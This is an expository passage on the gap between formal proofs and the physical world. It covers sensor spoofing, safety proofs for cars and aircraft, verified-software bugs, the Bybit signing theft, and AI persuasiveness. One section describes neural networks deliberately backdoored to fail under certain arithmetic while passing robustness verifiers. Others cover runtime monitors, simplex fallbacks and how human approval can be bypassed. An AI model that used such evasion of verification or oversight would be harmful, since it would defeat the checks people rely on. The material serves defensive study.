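The second claim can also be false when the device has no bug. In many devices, a wire connects the sensor to the chip that processes and protects its readings, and *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication* (2020) warns that an attacker can change a measurement on that wire. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents a formally verified system in which only authorised software can read a device's sensors. Its protection begins when a physical quantity is converted to digital form, so the proof doesn't cover anything that goes wrong before then.

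In 2020, Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK*, proposed a general model of that earlier stage. They describe a sensor as a chain of components. The first turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal, others amplify and filter it, and the last converts it into a number. In simplified notation, if x is the stimulus, n the ordinary noise that enters along the way and f the combined effect of the components, the reading y is

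y = f(x, n)

An attacker who can reach the sensor with sound, light or radio waves adds interference a:

y = f(x, n + a)

Each component treats whatever it receives as valid, which Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust". A signing chip at the end of this chain signs the reading y, and the signature is valid whether or not anyone has interfered with the measurement. Interference can also break the bounds on measurement error that proofs about controllers rely on, since a bound that is realistic for the noise n may not hold for an error a that somebody has chosen.

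Yan and colleagues collected attacks on sensors as different as car radars, touchscreens and pacemaker leads. Several of these use sound against motion sensors, which contain tiny moving parts. Loud sound at certain frequencies can make a gyroscope's output seem random and prevent a drone from flying properly. Another experiment used a toy car that is steered by tilting a phone. The researchers controlled the car with sound while the phone stayed still.

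In 2019 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues in Tokyo and Michigan showed that laser light could make the microphones in voice assistants register commands that nobody had spoken.

Satellite navigation has a similar weakness. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to lead a yacht off course, in a test the crew had agreed to. The yacht's receiver picked up the radio waves correctly, but the position inferred from them was wrong. Whether the measurement itself was wrong is debatable, because it depends on whether a receiver measures radio waves or position.

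Yan and colleagues make this distinction by excluding attacks that change the thing the sensor measures. If somebody warms a thermometer with a hairdryer, it still correctly measures the temperature of the air next to it, like the thermometer beside the radiator. They exclude fake fingers on fingerprint readers for the same reason, along with milk adulterated with melamine to raise its nitrogen content. A television in front of a camera is the same kind of deception. Yan and colleagues say that the remedies for such cases normally lie outside the sensor, in extra checks or additional sensors.

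Designers have more ways to stop attacks on the sensor itself, because these attacks consist of several steps and Yan and colleagues argue that blocking any one of them can be enough. But manufacturers have mostly fixed vulnerabilities one at a time, after somebody has found them. Five years after Yan and colleagues' paper, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, still described knowledge of these hardware weaknesses as fragmented, which makes it a poor starting point for the provably valid sensors that some designers of safe AI have called for.

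*Sensor Security* (2022) blames the problem mainly on the lack of encryption in the physical signal before it reaches the sensor, and calls encrypting it the "ultimate" solution. This could work where the signal's source can hold a key. A lidar, for example, measures distance with its own laser pulses and could give them a secret pattern. But a flooded street cannot encrypt the sunlight it reflects. Even a source that holds a key may not be enough. Europe's Galileo satellites sign their navigation messages, but a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which the signature does not cover.

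### Does a second sensor help?

Adding a second sensor helps most when whatever fools the first is unlikely to fool the second. For example, the iPhone's depth check caught all eight recaptures and wrongly flagged one original among the same 16 photographs that Liu and colleagues had shown to people. It does well because a television can reproduce the colours of a street but not its depth.

Suppose that three sensors measure the same quantity, each is wrong once in 100 readings, and a computer accepts whatever two of them agree on. If their errors are independent, the probability p of an error is 0.01 for each, and the probability that at least two are wrong at once is

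3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

This is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 100 in 10,000 for a single sensor. Suppose that in 10 readings out of 10,000, some physical cause, such as ice or a loud noise, makes all three sensors wrong at once. The total rises to about 13 in 10,000, and adding more sensors of the same kind would not bring it below 10 in 10,000.

An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after a failure of this sort. The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. French investigators found that water had got into two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. The water froze during the flight and stuck both sensors at similar values. The computers were designed to reject a reading that differed strongly from the other two, so they rejected the only working sensor. The aircraft therefore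 had no automatic stall protection during a low-speed test, and all seven people on board died.

The ice got there by accident, but an attacker can deliberately look for a shared cause. For example, a life-size model of a scene would give a camera the right colours and its depth sensor the right distances. Sony's cameras capture the image and the depth on one sensor, along a single light axis. This makes it hard to use one scene for the image and another for the depth, but a single sensor fault could affect both.

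The news desk can apply the same reasoning to the flooded street. A second signed picture from the same photographer adds little, because whoever staged the first could have staged the second. Pictures taken from different angles by several photographers who don't know each other, together with a reading from the river gauge, are much stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of anything except a flood that would produce them all. The editor still has to find out whether the photographers know each other, which can't be determined from their signatures.

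## What does a proof about a controller say about the machine it controls?

A controller acts on its sensor readings at once, whereas a misleading photograph does no harm until somebody believes it. The computer in a car or an aircraft reads its sensors many times a second and calculates how hard to brake or steer, or how steeply to climb.

Engineers can prove that such a controller keeps its machine safe, but for this they need a model of the machine as well as of the program. They describe the program as a series of separate steps and the machine by differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. A model that combines the two is called a hybrid system, and a typical safety theorem about it has the form

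init → [(control; motion)*] safe

The star means that the program and the machine take turns any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula therefore means that a system that starts in a state satisfying "init" never reaches an unsafe state. In the notation of the zoo turnstile, "control" describes a program that meets S, "safe" is R, and W consists of "init" and the equations of motion.

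### A car that has to stop

Suppose that a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, that the gap between them is d, and that the brakes reduce the speed by b metres per second every second. While the car is braking,

d′ = −v and v′ = −b

where the dash marks a rate of change. The rule for the controller is to start braking while the gap is still at least v²/(2b).

The proof that this rule works is short. The quantity 2bd − v² changes at a rate of 2b(−v) − 2v(−b), which is zero, so it stays constant while the car brakes. If it is zero or more at the start, 2bd can never fall below v², so the gap can never become negative and the car stops in time from any speed.

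At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and with b = 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If it starts braking 30 metres away, the proof guarantees that it will stop with 5 metres to spare.

On a wet road, b may be only 5. The car then needs 40 metres to stop, and from 30 metres away it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The controller followed its rule and the theorem is still valid, but the equation v′ = −8 was false on that road.

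### Safe regions for aircraft

The same method works on much larger systems. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. It advises the pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either, but never to turn. The requirement is that no other aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

ACAS X finds its advice in a huge table of scores, which its designers computed in advance from the probabilities of what two aircraft might do. Checking the table directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases, according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, went about it in three steps:

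1. For each piece of advice they worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice cannot come too close to the other aircraft.
2. They proved with KeYmaera, a proof assistant for hybrid systems, that these regions really are safe.
3. They compared the regions with the advice in the table.

A simple case shows how a safe region is calculated. Two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, closing at 1,000 feet per second. One pilot receives an ACAS X instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Under the model's assumptions, she accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. At that minimum, she reaches the target rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 of the 100 feet she needs. The remaining 61 feet take another 2.4 seconds. The gap closes by about 5,550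 feet during the whole manoeuvre and must still be 500 feet at the end, so the climb is safe only if it begins when the aircraft are at least 6,050 feet apart.

If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the distance grows to at least 11,050 feet. The proof requires more than that, because it allows for her climbing or descending the wrong way until she responds.

The third step connects the theorem with a real product. Jeannin and colleagues found parts of the table that were provably safe and others where following the advice could lead to a near-collision, and they reported both to the development team. A mismatch is not always a fault, because ACAS X can correct its advice a moment later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the proof to advice that is safe only if a correction follows, which revealed further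 unexpected behaviour.

The 2015 proof about ACAS X assumes that the system knows the position and speed of both aircraft perfectly, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. It also assumes that the pilot starts following the system's advice within five seconds (three for the most urgent advice) and continues to follow it. Jeannin and colleagues write that the restrictions on the flight paths "weaken the overall safety guarantees", but defend them by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That describes ordinary traffic fairly well, but it is less accurate in the seconds before a collision, when the other pilot may also have noticed the danger.

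### The Warsaw landing

An assumption about wheels was central to a landing accident in 1993. Spoilers and thrust reversers help airliners slow down on the runway. Spoilers are panels that destroy the wings' lift, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight can be disastrous. In 1991 a reverser opened in mid-air on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died.

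The Airbus A320's computers therefore held both devices back until there were signs that the aircraft had landed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions:

- The spoilers opened if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
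- The reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 was landing at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and was flying faster than usual. The pilot banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left landing-gear leg did not compress properly until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The wheels did not meet the alternative condition in that time either. The commission thought the tyres were probably aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, from the beginning. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

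The braking logic did what its designers had specified, so S held. W included the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon compresses both landing gear legs or spins up both sets of wheels, and this was false for nine seconds. A proof that the software followed its rules would have been correct, but it would not have helped.

The stopping rule for the car gives a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The commission put the average deceleration at about 2.1 m/s². At first contact the aircraft was moving at 87 m/s, so it needed about 1,800 metres to stop and had 2,030 metres of runway left. When the left leg compressed, the aircraft was moving at 79 m/s and needed about 1,490 metres, but only 1,275 were left. The true figures are less favourable, since tyres grip worse on water at higher speed.

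The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the pilots had landed too fast with a tailwind well above the permitted limit and could still have broken off the landing. It also found that the design of the logic had limited what they could do, and it asked Airbus to consider an emergency override. An override would replace the premise about wheels and shock absorbers with the premise that no pilot ever uses the override in the air.

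### The computer beneath the controller

A theorem about a control rule concerns mathematics, while a vehicle runs compiled code on an operating system and a chip. The developers of the verified kernel seL4 publish a full list of what they have not proved. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main items are these:

- About 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code (on ARM processors) are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the system.
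- The hardware works as its manual describes, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, as many network cards can, do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers know that the last item is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes. They therefore limit the conclusion to the channels in the model. The second item excludes interposers and anything else someone with physical access to a server might do.

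This list is a strength of seL4 because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers think that further research could remove most of these points, but they do not expect to remove them all, and write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". They also caution that users may expect behaviour from the kernel that nobody has yet stated as a property, let alone proved.

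### Where testers found the bugs

If proofs work as advertised, the bugs in verified software should lie outside the verified part. Several groups have looked.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, and they compared how each program behaved when translated by different compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs (*Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

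One of the compilers tested with Csmith was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of it correct. Its errors were in the unproved parts. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues, who found it "striking" that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, despite about six years of processor time.

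CompCert also had a fault at the boundary with the hardware. Its formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, because the developers assumed that a later tool would reject numbers that were too large, which it did.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that let many computers work together reliably. Code review and testing still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave customers wrong results. The bugs came from violated assumptions. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the passage on where they were: in the specifications, the tools around the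 proof, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols after looking for more than eight months.

A case from 2026 fits the pattern, and here AI systems did the proving. Zlib is a compression library that countless programs use. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted it to the Lean language, got it through the existing tests and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. (On its own this would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so the tests and the other theorems matter.)

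*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, the verified program in the title, for a weekend. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs elsewhere. The code that reads archive files, about which nothing had been proved, could crash on a file with a false size in its header. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code beneath every Lean program, which the proofs assumed was correct. This bug could make a program write past the end of its memory, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

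The proof checker can have bugs too. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for an error in its kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could have made it accept any statement, even a false one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another bug, which made a bogus proof of a few lines appear as checked. Neither bug gives much reason to doubt proofs that people or AI systems wrote in good faith, since such a proof would have to trigger the error by accident. The bugs matter more when a proof's author might want to cheat. The recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs was immune to the July bug, and a reader can also run a proof through several kernels written by different people.

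The proved parts held up very well in all these studies, but this does not show that proof was the best use of the effort. Jones (2017), in the same mailing-list discussion as Faria, objected that proved software should be compared with software that other people had checked by other methods at the same cost. None of these studies made that comparison.

The most practical evidence comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2012. It rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components. A team of professional hackers had easily broken into the original quadcopter. After the rebuild, they had six weeks and the source code but could not get in. For the helicopter, DARPA started them with control of one part of the onboard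 computer. They could disrupt that part but could not reach the flight controls.

HACMS does not fully answer Jones, because some of the benefit must come from the engineers' redesign of the systems, which kept a fault in one part from spreading. It does show that verified components in an aircraft can withstand capable attackers. But the hackers were attacking the software, and a helicopter with a perfect kernel will still follow a false satellite signal.

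### Two ways of adding the same numbers

Equations of motion use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but most computers round them to floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. This hardly matters for the braking car, because an error in the seventh digit is much less than a millimetre. But a neural network adds up thousands of products, and its answer can depend on a tiny difference between two totals.

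Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Therefore

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, both sums give 1. Graphics chips do many additions at once, and the order of the additions can differ between machines or even between runs.

A neural network that classifies images is robust at a given image if it gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. Programs called verifiers can prove this by calculating bounds on the network's output over the whole neighbourhood. The proof is about the network as a function of real numbers, but the program people run is a slightly different function.

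Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT exploited the difference in 2021. They picked images for which a verifier could only just prove robustness, then found nearby images that the running network classified differently, even though the proof had ruled out any such images.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can make the gap as wide as they like. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added hidden switches that respond to the arithmetic of the computer it runs on. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, with the same software on a graphics chip, classified 98.11 per cent correctly when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

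They then gave the sabotaged networks to ten verifier set-ups. All ten detected the switch that responded to the number of images, because its bad behaviour fell within the limits the verifiers calculated, but they missed the one that responded to precision. Six missed a third kind, which became active in one of the eight environments tried. All ten missed the hardest kind, although none of those environments activated it.

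Szász and colleagues built their networks to fail, so the finding does not show that ordinary networks often fail in this way. It matters to a customer who buys a network from a stranger and relies on the certificate that comes with it. Verifying the network with more digits would not help, because the customer's computer would still round. Szász and colleagues have no finished solution, but they expect a sound verifier to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed format and a fixed order of operations. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. In either case, the type of arithmetic becomes one more premise in W, but it is easy to check.

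### Proving safety for a range of conditions

Engineers do not have to bet on a single value of b. They can prove the braking rule for every b from 5 upwards, which covers both the dry road and the wet one, and they can also allow for a sensor that overstates the gap by up to 3 metres. The car then has to start braking while the sensor still shows

20² / (2 × 5) + 3 = 43 metres

A model of this kind is a sound overapproximation if it allows everything the real car could do, and possibly more. Whatever engineers prove safe in the model is then safe on the road.

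Ice is still outside the range. With b = 1 the car needs 200 metres to stop, and from 43 metres away it hits the obstacle at nearly 18 m/s. The engineers could extend the range to include ice, but a car that brakes 203 metres from every obstacle in all weathers would be useless in a town. The range they choose is a compromise between how often the guarantee applies and how much the machine can do. The design of ACAS X involves a similar compromise, because pilots stop welcoming warnings when they get too many.

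Cleaveland and colleagues widened the model of ACAS X in the same way, dropping the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can manoeuvre freely within a fixed acceleration limit. The proofs cover vertical manoeuvres and, in a simpler model, horizontal ones. The limit must be low enough that the pilot's own aircraft can avoid a collision whatever the other does. Any proof would need such a condition, because a more agile aircraft could force a collision.

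The wider model also changed what the theorem guarantees. In the earlier work, every response that complied with safe advice avoided a near-collision. In the game, the theorem guarantees only that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids one, not that she will find it.

### What a runtime monitor can detect

Engineers can check during operation whether the world is behaving as the model predicts, instead of widening the model. A runtime monitor makes this comparison and switches to a safe fallback when the two differ. Choosing what to compare is difficult. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2014, derives the test from the proved model, along with a proof that the test is correct.

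For the car, the test might compare two speed readings taken a tenth of a second apart. If the brakes are on and b is at least 5, the speed should have dropped by at least 0.5 m/s. On ice it drops by about 0.1 m/s, so the monitor raises the alarm almost immediately, when the car has moved only 2 metres. But the car is then 41 metres from the obstacle and needs nearly 200 to stop. The monitor has correctly found that the premise is false, but too late for braking to prevent a collision. Detecting the ice earlier, for instance during a gentle test of the brakes on an empty stretch of road, would be more useful.

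A monitor also depends on the same sensors as the controller. Suppose the distance sensor has slipped in its mounting and always shows 15 metres too much. When it shows 43 metres, the true gap is 28. As the car brakes, the reading falls by the amount the model predicts, because a constant error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. Even on a road that is only wet, the monitor detects nothing wrong until the car hits the obstacle. Many cars also measure their speed from the rotation of the wheels. If the wheels lock on ice, the measured speed drops to zero and the brakes seem to be working very well. An attacker can try to produce the same effect by feeding a sensor false signals.

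A second sensor of a different kind could catch both errors, but no sensor helps with things the model leaves out. If the equations describe only one obstacle ahead, a monitor that checks them will not react to a lorry coming from the side.

The monitor's own code may also contain errors. VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, turns a proved model into a working controller with monitors and carries the proof down to the machine code. It handles rounding by replacing each real number with an interval that contains the true value and whose ends the computer can represent exactly. Bohrer and colleagues tried it on a small wheeled robot. After this, W contains mainly the physical world, and the monitors check part of it. If they detect that the robot has departed from the model, the robot can brake, but the theorem no longer guarantees that braking is enough.

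### A simple controller in reserve

Proofs are hardest for the controllers engineers most want to use, such as large neural networks. The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids having to prove anything about them. A complex controller normally drives the vehicle, and a second controller is simple enough to verify but can do little more than keep the vehicle safe. A switch, which also has to be verified, hands over to the simple controller before the vehicle reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

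In the braking example, a neural network could drive in any way as long as the measured gap stayed above the safe distance. At 20 m/s that distance is 43 metres plus the 2 metres the car covers between checks, so the switch takes over and brakes at 45 metres. The proof holds however many errors the network contains.

Handing control to a simple controller is a good defence against bad software, and probably the most useful of these techniques for AI, because the proof does not depend on how the network works. It protects much less against false assumptions about the world, because the simple controller uses the same brakes on the same road, and the switch often relies on the same distance sensor. If the proof assumes more grip than an icy road provides, the car can crash even when the handover works as planned.

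The design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an airliner has to keep flying. Jeannin and colleagues point out that when two aircraft are head-on at the same height and too close to manoeuvre, no advice can prevent a near-collision. An aircraft's fallback therefore has to take over while there is still room to turn or climb, and the proof has to include an assumption about how much room that takes.

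## What happens when the last step depends on a person?

The simplex design gives control of a car to a simpler program when a neural network is about to drive it into danger. Many other systems rely on a person's decision instead. For example, a bank may release a large payment only after two managers approve it, and a company may let an AI agent delete files only after an employee clicks "allow".

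People have two roles in such schemes. Approvers put something into the formal system, such as a signature or a click, and the system acts on it. Readers take something out, such as a decrypted message or an AI's answer, after which the system's rules no longer apply to it, just as encryption no longer protects a film once it is on the screen.

Both roles add premises to W. Approval protects an owner only if people approve only what they understand and want. Encryption keeps a plan secret only if every listed recipient should be on the list and tells no one else.

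### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept part of its customers' ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules. Bybit's staff operated it through a website run by a company called Safe.

On 21 February 2025 Bybit was moving ether from this wallet to one it used for daily business, a transfer that Bybit (2025) described as scheduled and routine. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve it. In posts quoted in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), Zhou wrote that all the signers had seen the correct address on a page from Safe's real site. But the data they signed replaced the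 program that controlled the wallet with the thieves' own, which let them take more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion. Within days, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used it to propose a disguised transaction. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes investigators from the security firm Sygnia, who found malicious code designed specifically to target Bybit's signers.

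The cryptography guaranteed that the holders of the required keys had signed the transaction's exact bytes and that nobody had changed them since. That guarantee held in the Bybit hack, for which Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) counts valid signatures from three of the six people entitled to sign. But the signers believed that the bytes described a transfer to another Bybit wallet. No signature scheme can check what signers believe, because their belief is not part of the message.

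Bybit (2025) announced that outside experts had found no compromise of its infrastructure, and Safe said that reviewers had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts or source code. Both findings can be right, because the fault was in the page that Safe's service delivered to Bybit's staff. A customer who had inspected Bybit's computers and Safe's published code might have found nothing wrong with either.

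Requiring several signatures protects well against one careless or dishonest employee, but Bybit's signers all relied on the same website. Their approvals matched because they shared a source of error, much like the readings from the two frozen sensors on the Airbus near Perpignan.

### The Signal group chat

A month later, a journalist for *The Atlantic* revealed that he had been in a group chat in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and other top officials discussed plans for air strikes in Yemen. The chat was on Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the members of a conversation can read them. Somebody had added the journalist by mistake. *Hegseth could have endangered troop safety with Signal chat*, by Matza and Epstein, reports that he later published what he had read.

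No one had to break the encryption to read the messages, because the app delivered them in readable form to every member of the group, as it should. The app can establish that a message will reach the phone that holds a particular key, but not that the phone's owner should know about an air strike. The group relied on the assumption that every member should know, which was false.

The Pentagon's inspector general reported on Hegseth's conduct in December 2025. PBS's *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal* (2025) says that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the material but broke internal rules by sending it from his personal phone on an unapproved app. OPB's *Pentagon watchdog finds Hegseth risked the safety of U.S. forces* (2025) says the inspector general was concerned that a foreign adversary might have intercepted it. Even perfect encryption would not remove this concern,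 because it protects a message between phones but not on a phone that somebody has broken into.

### What you see is what you sign

Bybit lacked a property that designers of signature systems call "what you see is what you sign". *A Framework for Secure Digital Administration* (2019) lists it among the requirements for signing official documents and calls for a device that displays them reliably. An ordinary computer is poorly suited to this because anyone who takes control of it can show the user one document and submit another for signature.

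The usual remedy is to keep the secret key inside a small device with an independent trusted display, where the user reads the transaction before pressing a button. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains why the separate display is essential. If the wallet is a program on the user's computer, or a device without a display, an attacker who controls the computer can show legitimate details everywhere the user might look. With a separate display, the user can detect the substitution and refuse to sign. The paper presents this as a theorem, but the theorem covers only whether the user *can* detect the substitution, not whether they will.

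Zhou had such a device, made by Ledger. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he admitted, in a livestream two hours after the theft, that he had not checked the transaction on it before signing. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an investigator at the analytics firm Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM that the signers had approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware.

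Checking might not have helped them much, since wallets often show a request as a long string of hexadecimal digits or as structured code. *SmartOTPs* (2018) found two hardware wallets that displayed only the first 24 and 35 bytes of a transaction's data, respectively, so a user could read the whole screen and still miss a change in the rest. Signing without seeing all the details is common and is known as blind signing. The law firm Mishcon de Reya attributes it partly to the displays' technical limits and partly to convenience.

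The alternative is clear signing, in which the wallet shows users everything in a form they can verify. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, built a program that translates a request into plain language and marks the risks. In a test with 128 people, those who used it were better at spotting risky requests than those with a standard wallet screen, and found the task less tiring. But the user has to trust the translation. If the program runs on the same compromised page as the original request, an attacker can falsify both the request and its translation.

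A designer can also ask less of the person. European payment rules require the code that authorises a payment to be specific to its amount and payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) applies the same idea to cryptocurrency, using independent signing machines that work out what a transaction's exact bytes would do. Replacing a wallet's program, as happened at Bybit, would need a separate approval procedure, so an executive who thinks he is approving a routine transfer no longer has to notice that it isn't one. In the turnstile's notation, a premise about human attention has become part of S, although someone still has to list correctly which operations need separate approval.

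### How often do people check?

Qin and Duan asked 50 wallet users what they look at before signing. 78 per cent said the amount and 71 per cent the recipient's address, but few mentioned technical fields such as the expiry time. When asked what they trusted, 64 per cent named familiar wallets or brands, and only 32 per cent relied on data they could verify. Bybit's signers saw a familiar page showing the right amount and the right address.

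These are survey answers, and people probably check less than they say. *EthClipper* (2021) quotes a representative of one wallet maker as saying that most users "either verify the first/last characters or none at all". This is one employee's impression, but the employee had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

In a second study, Qin and Duan showed 30 people eight simulated requests and asked which they would sign. Forty per cent would have signed a phishing request, one designed to trick them. More worryingly, just as many people would have signed a request from a suspicious contract as a harmless, ordinary request to spend money (13 of the 30 in each case). Participants refused most requests of both kinds, but their caution did little to help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The sample was small and nobody's money was at stake.

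A visible signature can even make people less careful. Users who tested a document-signing system described in *Digital Dotted Lines* (2024) trusted signatures without good reason, for example when the signer had attached irrelevant personal data. They tended to take ticks and the word "valid" to mean the document was trustworthy.

### Does the recorded vote match the voter's intention?

Electronic voting has the same problem in a harder form. An exchange could telephone its executives to ask what they meant to sign, but election officials can't do this, because the ballot is secret and only the voter knows whom they meant to choose.

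Cryptographers therefore divide the task into three parts: the machine must cast the vote as the voter intended, the system must record it as cast, and the count must include it as recorded. Mathematics can handle most of the last two. The system publishes every vote in encrypted form, voters check that theirs is listed, and anyone can verify a proof that the total is correct. But if the machine encrypts a vote for the wrong candidate, that vote will still pass all these checks.

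In 2006, Josh Benaloh, a cryptographer at Microsoft, proposed a way for voters to test a voting machine. The machine encrypts the vote and commits to the result, for instance by printing a code. The voter then decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the machine has to reveal how it did the encryption, and the voter can use another device to check which candidate it encrypted. The opened ballot is no longer secret, so the voter discards it and starts again. Because the machine has to commit before the voter decides, it can't limit its cheating to ballots that won't be checked.

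The arithmetic is the same as for inspectors who sample AI chips. If one voter in a hundred challenges the machine at random and it tries to alter 500 votes, the chance that none of those votes is challenged is about 0.7 per cent. A few voters can therefore protect the rest, as long as they notice and report any alteration that a challenge reveals.

Many places use voting machines that print a paper ballot for the voter to read. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a mock election with machines that secretly changed one choice on each printout. Without prompting, only 40 per cent of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Reminders to check the printout, especially against a written list of choices, helped considerably.

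At a rate of 6.6 per cent, a machine that altered 100 ballots would lead to about seven complaints. Somebody would almost certainly complain, but officials would have to decide whether those seven voters had found a fraud or pressed the wrong button, and the other 93 votes would still be wrong. Even so, an election gives voters many chances to catch a faulty machine, whereas Bybit's signers had only one transaction to check, and nobody could reverse it.

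### When the output is an argument

While someone approving a payment compares two addresses, someone deciding whether an AI system may go ahead with a plan often has to rely on the system's own explanation, which may be persuasive even if it is wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, an AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

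The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

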